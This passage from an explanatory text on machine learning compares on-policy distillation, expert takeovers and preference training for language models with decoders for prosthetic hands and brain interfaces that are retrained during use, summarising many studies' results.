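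forward KL = Σ π_T(a | s) ln [π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | s)]

reverse KL = Σ π_S(a | s) ln [π_S(a | s) / π_T(a | s)]

where each sum runs over every token a that could come next in state s. Both are zero if the two models agree exactly. If the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere, like the smallest networks that Viano and colleagues tested, the choice between them affects which errors it makes.

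Suppose the task is to find 15% of 80, and the next word can be "multiply", "divide" or "add". The first two can both begin a correct calculation (80 × 15 ÷ 100 or 80 ÷ 100 × 15), but "add" can't. Here are a teacher and two possible students:

| | "multiply" | "divide" | "add" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
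| Broad student | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The broad student is closer to the teacher by forward KL, and the narrow student is closer by reverse KL. The narrow student has a high forward KL because it almost never writes "divide", which the teacher writes 39% of the time. That word contributes 0.39 × ln(0.39/0.01), or 1.43, and the other terms bring the total down to 1.13. The broad student has a high reverse KL because it writes "add" 30% of the time, while the teacher writes it 1% of the time. That word contributes 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.01), or 1.02. Forward KL penalises a student for leaving out words the teacher might write, while reverse KL penalises it for writing words the teacher rarely writes. The narrow student is better for a maths problem because it starts wrongly 1% of the time instead of 30%.

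The program doesn't have to compute the whole sum. When the broad student writes "add", the score is ln(0.01/0.30), or −3.40. For "multiply" it is +0.41 and for "divide" +0.26. Weighted by how often the student writes each word, these scores average −0.78, the negative of the reverse KL. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that supervised fine-tuning works the same way for forward KL, replacing the full sum with the tokens that the teacher happened to write.

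If training scores only what the student writes, a student that never writes "divide" cannot learn from the scores that "divide" is a good choice. Thinking Machines therefore usually fine-tune the student on expert text first, so that it has some chance of writing the kind of text the teacher would write.

The direction of the KL and the source of the states are separate choices. For example, training on DAgger's labels amounts to using forward KL with on-policy data. A comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and on-policy distillation usually changes the loss as well as the states and the freshness of the data.

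### Distillation compared with fine-tuning

Agarwal and colleagues helped to establish on-policy distillation in 2024. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that the method outperformed supervised distillation while using a twentieth of the training set.

In 2025, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition. Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers to 400,000 prompts had brought it to 60%. The distillation took about 150 updates and some 77,000 prompts, whereas Thinking Machines estimate that reaching 70% by fine-tuning alone would have taken about two million prompts in total.

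The Qwen team reported results for a similar starting model that scored 55.0%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. This saving in GPU-hours depends on already having a strong teacher, whereas reinforcement learning can improve a model without one.

On-policy distillation can also restore skills that fine-tuning has damaged. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then used the original model as the teacher, with chat prompts unrelated to the company. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose further, to 41%.

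A model can get worse even when it is trained to copy its own text. Qwen3-32B became worse at following instructions after Thinking Machines fine-tuned it on answers it had written. According to Thinking Machines, each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so every update changes the model a little. The fixed answers then no longer match what the updated model would write.

### Whether the text has to be fresh

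Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, found that students often learn no more from text they have just written than from fixed text, even though fixed text can go out of date, provided that the teacher scores the text. In their method, Semi-OPD, the student writes all its answers once, before training begins. The program then trains the student on those answers with the same loss as on-policy distillation, recomputing the student's probabilities as the student changes.

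Researchers compared training on fixed text with on-policy distillation, using 17 pairs of student and teacher models with 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. Both methods used the same maths prompts in the same order, the same teacher, the same number of answers per update and the same limit on answer length. Averaged over training, fixed text did better in 14 of the 17 pairs, though by less than one percentage point in four of them. Its largest lead at the end of training was 13.1 points, for a student with 14 billion parameters and a teacher with 235 billion. The paper's headline gain of 13.6 points comes from a less even comparison, in which on-policy distillation was allowed longer answers. Training on fixed text was also up to 11 times faster, partly because the teacher scored the text only once.

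The result depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap between the 64 tokens that each model ranked most likely at every point in the student's answers. At 62.5% overlap, a 1.7-billion-parameter student finished 9.5 points higher when trained on fixed text than on fresh text, while at 86.8% another student finished 2.6 points higher on fresh text. Across all the pairs, the correlation between overlap and the advantage of fixed text was −0.73.

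When Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's fixed answers with the teacher's for two student-teacher pairs and changed nothing else, the students did worse. This is more direct evidence for the value of training on the learner's own states than a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, because the loss and the teacher stayed the same. Collecting new states after every update, however, was often harmful. In the robot experiments of Ai and colleagues, most of the gain also came from a single batch of corrections, but later rounds still helped a little.

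Fresh text probably hurts because the teacher has to judge writing unlike its own. When the teacher and student were poorly matched, the student's answers grew longer during training and sometimes fell into loops of self-correction. Raising the limit on answer length made a poorly matched student worse and a well-matched one better. Zhao and colleagues tried training on only the first quarter of each fixed answer, using more answers to keep the number of tokens equal, but the students learned more slowly and ended with lower scores.

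For fixed text to work well, the student must already write reasonable answers. When Zhao and colleagues started from a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, its first answers were so poor that fresh text worked better.

### Teachers that pass on their faults

A teacher model doesn't get tired, but it can still be wrong in states it rarely visits. Yang and colleagues tested this with a two-billion-parameter student and an eight-billion-parameter teacher, both able to read images. On-policy distillation and fine-tuning used the same questions, prompt and starting model, but the number of updates differed, and fine-tuning used only the teacher's correct answers.

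On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the teacher completed 99% of its answers. With 300 training questions, on-policy distillation scored 82.6% and fine-tuning 79.9%. But the standard schedule had trained the fine-tuned model for too long on so few questions. With a better schedule, the gap shrank to 1.1 points, which could be chance. With all 3,000 questions, fine-tuning led by 1.5 points, also within the margin of error.

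On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, the teacher ran out of space before giving an answer 22% of the time. With 900 training problems, on-policy distillation scored 40.2% and fine-tuning scored 48.1%. The distilled students completed 63% of their answers and the fine-tuned students 76%, which accounted for 6.6 points of the 7.9-point gap in scores. When Yang and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to a student that had already been fine-tuned, its completion rate fell from 76% to 62%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in poorly matched teacher-student pairs, where switching to fresh text lowered a better-trained student to the level that on-policy distillation reached alone.

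Much of fine-tuning's advantage on Geometry3K came from the filter. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned students on every completed teacher answer, right or wrong, they recovered a good part of the gain. On-policy distillation has no such filter, because the teacher scores whatever the student writes. The teacher's fault was also systematic, unlike the random noise that Sriraman and colleagues studied, which averages out over many labels. When Yang and colleagues had the teacher continue the students' unfinished answers, it rarely reached a conclusion, even with the correct answer in its prompt. They caution that this may accompany the students' failure to finish rather than cause it.

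### Expert models that take over from agents

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task over many turns, using tools. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them and runs tests. Each action is a whole turn, and the state includes everything the tools have returned. If the agent edits the wrong file, an expert model can take over and demonstrate how to recover, which a low score on that turn doesn't show.

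*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects this approach to the token-by-token method. The teacher writes a short step from points in the student's text. The method becomes ordinary fine-tuning when the steps are very long and approximates on-policy distillation when they are very short.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a student model start fixing a software bug, then handed the task to an expert model at a randomly chosen turn, up to the thirtieth. The expert saw the history so far, with no hint that another model had produced it. They kept a run only if the repaired code passed its tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns.

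Their larger student had 32 billion parameters, and the expert was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Before this training, the student solved 31.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. After training on 3,000 complete expert runs, it solved 36.0%. With 961 corrected runs and 961 complete ones, it solved 39.0%, 23 more tasks than with 2,000 complete runs. Those last two training sets had roughly the same number of runs, but the cost of using the expert was not matched, since Lauffer and colleagues discarded runs that failed their tests. The mixture also worked better than corrected runs alone.

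Which turns the student copied mattered as much as it did for robots. When Lauffer and colleagues trained the larger student on its own turns as well as the expert's, it scored 31.8%, compared with 40.0% in the best version, even though every run had ended in success. This made no difference for a student with seven billion parameters. They also removed runs in which the agent kept repeating an action or reading files. These made up only 3.6% of the larger student's data, but leaving them in reduced its score to 36.4%.

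Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, used a method closer to the original DAgger, with whole turns as the actions. The teacher labelled every turn and also took some turns itself, fewer as training went on. In a variant, the student acted up to a certain turn and the teacher finished the run. Li and colleagues call this variant "AggreVaTe-style", although it copies the teacher's actions and doesn't learn their costs. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that two students solved:

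| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger solved about 20 more tasks than fine-tuning with the smaller student and about 30 more with the larger one. All these methods were allowed the same number of runs and updates, but that didn't mean the same amount of work for the teacher. DAgger's teacher had to write a complete action at every turn, while in on-policy distillation the teacher only scored the student's actions.

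The smaller student's progress suggests why the teacher's help mattered early in training. After 3,000 training samples, DAgger had reached 20% on a subset of 100 tasks, while on-policy distillation had reached 13%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak student often getting stuck, which left the teacher scoring unproductive runs. Fine-tuning levelled off after reaching a best score of 20%, while DAgger rose to 26%.

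### Counting what the expert model costs

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares takeovers with complete expert runs by the teacher's total cost, including output that the filters reject. The student first trains on complete runs, and the teacher then takes over from it at random points. All the takeovers were collected in one round.

On HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, the student trained with two-turn takeovers scored 0.5 points higher than the best cloned student and cost 20% less. On a set of 70 command-line tasks, the student trained with three-turn takeovers scored 5.4 points higher and cost 83% less, although the 95% confidence interval for that gain ran from 0.4 to 10.4 points. On ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the student clearly improved on its initial version only when the teacher stayed in control until the task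 was finished. That student scored 1.1 points higher than the best cloned student, which could be due to chance, and cost only 5% less.

Very short takeovers saved little computation and led to lower scores. The teacher has to process the student's whole history before its first turn, which takes a lot of computation, but it can reuse most of that computation in later turns. On the command-line tasks, three turns took 11% more computation than one but raised the score by 7.8 points. Long takeovers have a different problem, because their later turns show states that the teacher has created and the student may seldom reach.

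Calling the teacher only when the student had failed also reduced the teacher's total cost, by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by half a point, but this drop almost disappeared when the student copied only the teacher's first three turns in each takeover.

Brief takeovers also outperformed on-policy distillation in another ALFWorld test, where the student had only half a billion parameters. The student started at 71.5% in unfamiliar homes and reached 77.2% with takeovers, using 0.67 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. On-policy distillation never got above 72.9%, even with 9.9 GPU-hours. Takeovers also need only the teacher's text, whereas on-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities, which human experts can't supply and many commercial models don't disclose.

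### Fresh and fixed preference labels

Many developers train language models on preferences: a person or program sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the classic approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and its scores then guide the language model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, minimising

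−ln σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Here Δ is the logarithm of an answer's current probability minus the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

This works with any pair of answers, whoever wrote them. But a fixed pair may teach the model to avoid a mistake it never makes or has already stopped making. *Is On-Policy data always the Best Choice* (2025) compares the probabilities that several models gave to answers for 2,000 prompts. Each model tended to give higher probabilities to its own answers than to answers from elsewhere, so pairs written by other models cover text that the learner is less likely to produce.

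*CroCo* (2026) tests whether the source of the answers affects training. The language model EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it was trained on pairs of its own answers. When the pairs were written by a smaller model, aya-3B, and everything else stayed the same, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or negative. The smaller model's answers may have been worse, but they were good enough to improve aya-3B itself in 11 of 14 settings. The experiment supports training a model on its own answers, though it doesn't test whether those answers have to be recent.

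An earlier study, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), did test new answers. A first round of DPO with fresh data balanced reward against distance from the starting model better than offline DPO did with more data.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of freshness in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 choices between pairs of its own answers. In the offline version, all the answers came from the starting model. In the periodic version, an updated model wrote new answers after every 25,600 choices, and in the online version after every 64. A fourth version also estimated which pair would be most informative. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the program selected the pair that 100 small prediction networks disagreed about most.

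All three versions with newer answers outperformed the offline one. The fourth needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the offline version achieved with 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from both newer answers and better question selection, so it overstates the effect of newer answers alone. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold reduction at one million choices, but that figure comes from extending the curves well beyond their data.

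Fresh answers weren't enough by themselves. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every training signal. When they updated the language model directly from the rater's choices, without a reward model, it did only somewhat better than the offline version. The rater in all these tests was a program based on a larger Google model, which also judged the final results. It could answer 64 new questions after every update without delay, which would be hard to arrange with people.

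The main argument for fixed preference data is that it avoids this extra work during training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that online methods often need a judge throughout training, and describes a compromise in which the model writes a batch of answers beforehand and developers mix the resulting pairs with existing data. *OffSeeker* (2026) takes a similar approach for a research agent. The agent attempts each task several times, and the developers pair each of its two best runs with each of its two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs after filtering, and training required no further runs.

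Fresh comparisons are also limited to answers the learner writes itself, as *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. If both answers to a maths problem use the wrong method, the rater can only pick the less bad one, whereas an expert who takes over can show the right method.

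## Prosthetic and brain decoders retrained during use

In an artificial hand, the *decoder* is the program that translates the user's muscle or nerve signals into movements. It is a policy whose state is mainly those signals and whose action is the next movement. The right action is the movement the user intends. Nobody else can observe that intention, whereas a teacher model training a language model can work out a good next word from the text. The user is the expert but also influences the next state, because people change their signals when they see the decoder make a mistake.

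### Learning from prompts

A myoelectric prosthesis uses electrodes to measure electromyographic (EMG) signals, the small voltages that muscles produce when they contract. Someone who has lost a hand can often still contract the forearm muscles that used to move it. In the simplest designs, one muscle opens the prosthetic hand and an opposing muscle closes it. Assigning a muscle to each movement becomes impractical with several fingers, so developers train a decoder to recognise patterns across all the electrodes.

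*Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (Freitag, Zbinden and colleagues, 2024) describes a decoder of this kind. It uses eight pairs of electrodes around the forearm. Twenty times a second, the program reduces the last 200 milliseconds of signal from each pair to four numbers, such as the average strength and how often the signal crosses zero. A small neural network turns these 32 numbers into a command for the thumb, index finger and middle finger, each of which can bend, straighten or stay still.

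A brain–computer interface uses the activity of neurons instead, typically to move a cursor or a robotic arm. Many use a *Kalman filter*, a decoder that estimates the current movement from the neurons' firing rates and the previous movement, on the assumption that movements change smoothly.

Both kinds of decoder need examples in which the intended movement is known. Developers usually show the user a prompt such as "close hand", ask them to make or attempt that movement, and label the signals with the prompt. This is behaviour cloning, with the prompts used in place of the expert's actions. Developers could record the real hand movements of able-bodied people instead, but an amputee or a paralysed person can't provide those.

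### Why accuracy on recordings misleads

During a prompted recording, users can concentrate on one movement and usually get no feedback from the decoder. In use, they vary how hard they contract their muscles, compensate with other movements and correct errors while trying to complete a task. Campbell, Eddy and colleagues argue in *Improving User-in-the-Loop Myoelectric Control Using Context Informed Incremental Learning* that these differences are why decoders trained on prompted recordings perform worse once the user is in control.

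Better recordings can close part of the gap with interactive training. People usually record with the arm in one position, although the same hand movement produces different signals when the arm points up or down. Woodward and Hargrove (2019), in *Adapting myoelectric control in real-time using a virtual environment*, asked participants to record once with the arm still and once while moving it freely. The recordings with movement gave able-bodied participants significantly better control.

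However, recordings made in advance cannot show how users will react to the finished decoder. Suppose a decoder often mistakes a bent index finger for a bent thumb. The user sees the thumb move and bends the index finger harder, or tenses the wrist as well. The new signal may not resemble anything in the recordings, so the decoder makes another mistake. As with a drifting car, the decoder's errors change its later inputs, but here they do so because the user tries to compensate. The review *Human motor decoding from neural signals* describes the same problem in brain interfaces, where users may change what they imagine to "learn" the decoder, which can alter the neural signals it depends on.

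A decoder's accuracy on recordings is a weak guide to its performance in use. In *Context-informed incremental learning improves both the performance and resilience of myoelectric control* (Campbell, Eddy and colleagues, 2024), a decoder that classified 79.5% of prompted signals correctly gave users better control than one that classified 87.8% correctly. Tests in which people control something, even something virtual, are more informative. *Control within a virtual environment is correlated to functional outcomes* (Hargrove, Miller and colleagues, 2018) found that, among nine people with above-elbow amputations, control in a virtual environment was related to how well they functioned with a physical prosthesis.

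### Eight rounds of a rhythm game

Freitag and colleagues retrained decoders on signals from a game. Fifteen able-bodied people aged 21 to 29 each took part in a single session of one to two hours. They made six three-second recordings of each movement, which the researchers used to train an initial decoder by supervised learning. The participants then played a game modelled on Guitar Hero, in which symbols showed them which fingers to move, when and for how long. The screen also displayed the decoder's output, so players could see its mistakes and adjust.

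The song lasted 137 seconds, or 2,740 decoder steps. It called for one of 12 finger movements in 1,200 of those steps and for rest in the other 1,540. The reward at each step was:

- +1 if the song called for a movement and the decoder produced exactly that movement;
- 0 if the song called for rest and the decoder produced rest;
- −1 in all other cases.

Correct rest earned no points because rest was so common. In early tests without this rule, the decoders became biased towards not moving. If correct rest had earned +1, a decoder that always output rest would have scored +340, gaining 1,540 points for resting and losing 1,200 for missed movements. With the reward that Freitag and colleagues chose, the same decoder would score −1,200.

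After each song, the researchers retrained the decoder on data from all the songs so far, and the participant played the same song again with the new version. They did this eight times. Retraining during a song could have slowed the game, and players would have had to adapt to a decoder that kept changing, so the researchers used Advantage Weighted Actor-Critic (AWAC), a form of reinforcement learning that can learn from stored data.

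In AWAC, a second network called the critic estimates the long-term reward of each action, which gives the action's advantage, A. The policy then learns to make stored actions more probable by maximising the average of

exp(A(s, a) / λ) ln π(a | s)

This amounts to behaviour cloning with a weight on every action. Freitag and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so an action with an advantage of +1 counts about eight times as much as one with an advantage of −1.

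Early on, many of the stored actions were mistakes, and the data contained few examples of correct ones. After every song, the program therefore replaced about 90% of the wrong actions with random movements and calculated a new reward for each by checking the new movement against the song.

At the end of the session, participants played the song once more with the original decoder, to show how much they had improved through practice alone. They also took a motion test with both decoders, in random order and without knowing which was which. They had up to ten seconds to produce each prompted movement. The table shows the averages. A normalised return of 0 is the lowest possible score for the song and 1 is the highest. An exact match is a step in which the decoder's whole output was correct.

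| Measure | Original decoder, first song | Original decoder, end of session | Decoder after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised return | 0.293 | 0.348 | 0.775 |
| Exact matches in the game | – | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Exact matches in the motion test | – | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The original decoder did worse than a decoder that never moved, which would have had a normalised return of 0.39. This was because it often moved fingers that the player was supposed to keep still. The returns and exact matches together show that, at the end of the session, it was right in about 32% of the steps that called for a movement and only 39% of those that called for rest. The retrained decoder was right in about 76% and 79%, respectively.

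The retrained decoder was also steadier. It changed its output an average of 406 times per song, compared with 672 for the original, although a perfect performance needed only 96 changes. Single-finger movements improved most. In the journal version of the study, Freitag, Karayiannidis and colleagues (2026) add that when the retrained decoder was wrong, it tended to output rest rather than another wrong movement, which is usually safer for someone holding a cup.

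The gain in the motion test was smaller. Freitag and colleagues suggest that people contract their muscles differently when they can concentrate on one movement at a time. The motion test also resembled the original recording session more than the game did, which may have favoured the original decoder.

### When retraining failed

The two participants who started with the worst decoders in the group also ended with poor ones. Participant 3's exact-match score in the motion test fell from 0.22 to 0.17. Participant 12's rose from 0.09 to 0.23, still far below the average of 0.60.

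Both participants had a normal signal-to-noise ratio, so bad electrode contact does not seem to be the explanation. Freitag and colleagues then calculated mutual information, which here measures how much information the muscle signals carry about the movements the player was supposed to make in the song. These two participants had the lowest values. Across all 15 participants, mutual information in the last round of training accounted for 85% of the variation in exact matches during the game, although two extreme cases can strongly affect such a figure in a group this small.

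The researchers conclude that the two participants probably produced the same movement in too many different ways. Low mutual information doesn't prove this, because moving late or using the wrong finger also lowers it. Participant 3's signals changed the most from song to song, but participant 12's changed the second most, and participant 12's decoder still improved. In either case, the song's labels didn't match the signals well, and more training on such data can't recover an intention that the signals don't contain.

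### Game data or reinforcement learning?

Calculating the reward required the correct movement for every step, which the song supplied. Freitag and colleagues could therefore have used the same songs for supervised learning. Labelling each step with the correct movement and retraining on all the data after every round would in effect have been DAgger.

Instead, the program guessed at random and checked its guesses against the song. With 12 movements and rest to choose from, about one guess in 13 is right, whereas supervised learning would have used the right answer every time. Reinforcement learning can also take later consequences into account, but there was little opportunity for that here because the decoder's output affected later steps only through the player's reaction, and a reward six steps (0.3 seconds) later counted half as much as an immediate one.

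The study has no such supervised comparison. The original and retrained decoders had the same network, electrodes and user, but they differed in learning method and in the source and amount of their data. The original decoder learned from about two minutes of prompted signals, and the retrained one also had about 18 minutes of game data. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the game's contribution from that of reinforcement learning. The extra data may also account for part of the gain.

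*Online Adaptation for Myographic Control of Natural Dexterous Hand and Finger Movements* (2024) reports much lower errors than traditional methods for nine able-bodied people controlling seven finger and wrist movements at once. But it combines reinforcement learning with a different kind of model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

Other researchers have retrained decoders on game data without reinforcement learning. In Woodward and Hargrove's game, players aimed a virtual crossbow at cubes and made the hand movement shown on each one. Every signal recorded while the crossbow was on target was added to the training data and labelled with the cube's movement, even if the decoder had misclassified it. This retraining significantly improved control when the initial recordings had been made with the arm still. Eight of the 16 able-bodied participants played with a fixed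 decoder, to separate the effect of retraining from that of practice. All four amputees received retraining, so the two effects can't be separated in their results.

Campbell and colleagues inferred the labels from where the player was trying to go. Players moved a crosshair towards planets with four hand and wrist movements, one for each direction. If the decoder moved the crosshair towards the planet, the program kept the decoder's output as the label. If the crosshair moved away, the program replaced the label with a direction that led towards the planet. When two directions did, such as "up" and "left" for a planet up and to the left, the program chose the one whose training signals were closer to the new signal.

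They measured control by throughput, which is the difficulty of reaching a target divided by the time taken. Difficulty is log₂(D/W + 1), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A target seven widths away has a difficulty of three bits, so reaching it in six seconds gives a throughput of 0.5 bits per second.

In the first experiment, 11 people started with one second of recorded signals per movement and then played a game for two minutes. Their throughput rose from 0.24 to 0.40 bits per second. A decoder trained on a full set of prompted recordings, which took about as long to collect, reached 0.41, so the game data were about as useful as the prompted recordings.

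The second experiment, with 21 other people, tested whether retraining could repair a decoder. Participants rotated the electrode armband by 45 degrees, which reduced accuracy on prompted signals from 87.8% to 48.3%. They then played for five minutes with each of several retraining methods. When the decoder learned from its own most confident outputs, only five people recovered enough control to complete the test. When it learned only from movements towards the planet, 14 people regained good control. All 21 recovered when it learned from relabelled mistakes. A decoder that rarely produces a correct movement has too few successes to learn from, so it needs its mistakes relabelled with the correct movement.

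The decoder retrained on both the successes and the relabelled mistakes reached a throughput of 0.61 bits per second, compared with 0.50 for the original decoder before the armband moved. But participants always tested the original decoder first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The retrained decoder also had five more minutes of data. *Context Informed Incremental Learning Improves Myoelectric Control Performance in Virtual Reality* (2025) extends the method to handling virtual objects and again reports better control.

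These studies show that supervised learning on game data can improve a decoder without reinforcement learning. They don't show whether supervised learning would have matched the results of Freitag and colleagues, who used different movements and a different test. To find out, researchers would have to train two decoders for each person, one with supervised learning and one with reinforcement learning, each on data from songs the person played using that decoder.

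### Recalibrating brain interfaces

Researchers working on brain interfaces had already used the user's presumed goal as a label. In a common laboratory task, the user steers a cursor to a target on a screen. ReFIT, short for recalibrated feedback intention-trained, assumes that the user always wants to move straight towards the target. It has two stages:

1. The user reaches for targets with a real arm, and the developers train a Kalman filter on the neural activity and the hand's movements.
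2. The user controls the cursor through this decoder. The developers keep the neural activity from this stage but rotate every recorded velocity so that it points at the target, and then retrain the decoder.

Suppose the target is directly to the right, but the decoder moves the cursor three millimetres right and four millimetres up, a total distance of five millimetres. ReFIT labels the neural activity at that moment with a movement of five millimetres to the right.

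Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2015), in *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning*, recognised this as a form of DAgger, with the decoder as the learner and the user's presumed intention as the expert. ReFIT retrains the decoder only once, but they describe how to retrain it after every reach. In early rounds, the program can blend the decoder's movement with the correct one, so that poor cursor control doesn't frustrate the user. Both the decoder and the expert then influence every step, whereas DAgger switches randomly between them.

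The expert in this scheme knows where the target is, but the decoder has only the neural activity and the cursor's current state. The decoder therefore cannot fully reproduce the expert's behaviour, and even the best decoder will make errors because neural signals are noisy. Merel and colleagues still expect labels for every step to lead to much faster learning than a reward that arrives only when the cursor reaches the target. If the assumed intentions are unreliable, they recommend combining the labels with the reward.

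ReFIT's rule works for a cursor but not for a whole arm, because many combinations of joint angles put the hand in the same place. Merel and colleagues therefore used a program that calculates the best next movement of every joint. They tested it on a simulated monkey arm with 26 joint angles, which had to touch a wand with two fingers. The decoder learned to control the shoulder and elbow within a few reaches and the fingers more slowly, since most reaches depended less on them. The tests did not include a real user, who might prefer a different path from the one the program calculates.

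In the simulations, retraining on all the data worked better than gradually forgetting old data. But the proof behind this compares the learner with the best single decoder for the whole period. If the neurons' behaviour changes, one decoder may not fit both old and new signals, and forgetting old data can help. Such changes are common because electrodes shift slightly in the brain and neurons may respond differently as the user learns a task. The 2026 review *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics* concludes that recalibration during use improves accuracy and can restore control after the signals drift, without interrupting the session.

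Experiments with monkeys support recalibration, though the size of the benefit varies. In *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements*, recalibration improved a neural-network decoder on every measure in both animals. The recalibrated network reached 2.29 bits per second, against 1.41 for a Kalman filter trained with ReFIT, but this compares two kinds of decoder rather than two training methods. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* found that ReFIT helped monkeys stop their fingers on target, but the overall gain was smaller than in earlier studies of arm movements. One suggested explanation is that fingers are naturally more precise than arms, which leaves less noise for the corrected labels to remove, but why ReFIT works is still not fully understood.

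The monkeys could also make the real movements needed for the first stage of training. In *Functional electrical stimulation and brain-machine interfaces for simultaneous control*, a monkey completed at least 375 trials by hand before control switched to the brain decoder. A paralysed person can't do this, so training has to start with imagined or attempted movements.

In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, two participants used ReFIT decoders. The third used a decoder that typically starts with prompted data and then adds data recorded while the user is in control. On some days, this decoder started with the previous session's settings, which shortened calibration. The researchers chose different decoders to show that success didn't depend on one design, so the trial doesn't measure how much recalibration contributed. *A high-performance brain–computer interface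 for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that a person with paralysis flew a quadcopter in a game using decoded finger movements.

All these ways of labelling signals require giving the program the user's goal. This is easy in a game or a calibration task, but not when someone is browsing the web or cooking. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a prosthesis could detect nearby objects and work out which grasps are likely. This would require more sensors, and a hand that relied entirely on them would give the user less control.

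### Teaching the user

Users learn to work with a decoder even if nobody retrains it. In the rhythm game, the original decoder's return rose during the session by about a ninth as much as the total gain with retraining. Players' signals also became more informative over the eight rounds, then less informative when players went back to the original decoder, so the decoder seems to affect how clearly people can express what they want. The final comparison may have been slightly unfair to the original decoder, because players had spent eight songs adapting to other versions.

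If the user and the decoder both keep changing, each has to keep adapting to the other. Freitag and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the decoder only between songs. Campbell and colleagues updated theirs every ten seconds. They chose that interval in pilot tests as a compromise between retraining the decoder effectively and giving users time to adjust.

Some researchers focus on helping users produce signals that the decoder can tell apart. In *Visual Feedback of Pattern Separability Improves Myoelectric Decoding Performance*, Yang, Lévay and colleagues (2025) showed people a three-dimensional view of their muscle signals as the decoder classified them. Each movement's calibration recordings appeared as a cluster of coloured points, and the current signal as a moving cursor. If the clusters for two grips overlapped, users could look for a different contraction that separated them,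 then record that grip again.

Twelve able-bodied beginners trained over ten sessions. Half used this display, and half used a virtual arm that showed only the decoder's output. Both groups used the same type of decoder, could recalibrate any movement and had the same time limit. The group with the new display completed more test trials, overshot targets less often and had higher throughput. The difference therefore came from what users could see, which helped them produce better training data and clearer signals.

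In *Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements*, Hodossy and Farina (2026) studied a simulated user that adapts to a fixed decoder. The user has a hand with 39 muscle-tendon units and produces artificial EMG signals. It first learned to move its fingers, and the researchers trained a decoder on the resulting signals. They then fixed the decoder and let the user keep learning by reinforcement learning. The user found ways of moving that improved decoding accuracy or reduced muscular effort. Such simulations could let developers test a decoder with an adapting user before recruiting real people, but this one is a proof of concept and doesn't model any particular person.

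*Simultaneous assessment and training of an upper-limb amputee using incremental machine-learning-based myocontrol* follows one amputee over several months. The participant practised everyday tasks with a prosthesis from the first session and often asked for a decoder update when a movement became unreliable. An update took 2.7 repetitions on average, while full retraining took 10 in the first phase and 20 in the third, when there were more movements to record. The researchers think people are more willing to request small updates than to start again. With only one participant and no comparison decoder, the study can't show how much the updates improved control.

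Training decoders on data from many people may also reduce the need for individual training. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) compares controllers that need no user calibration and tests them while people use them. Earlier work by Meta's CTRL-labs, cited by Freitag and colleagues, found that decoders generalised better with more data but still improved when fine-tuned for the individual.

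## Rewards made from users' reactions

In the game that trained prosthetic hands, the song specified the right movement at every moment. Everyday software seldom has such a reference. A programmer who ignores a suggested line of code doesn't say what she wanted instead, and someone who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer rarely writes a better one. But developers get such reactions from millions of people every day, at almost no cost, and can turn them into rewards for reinforcement learning.

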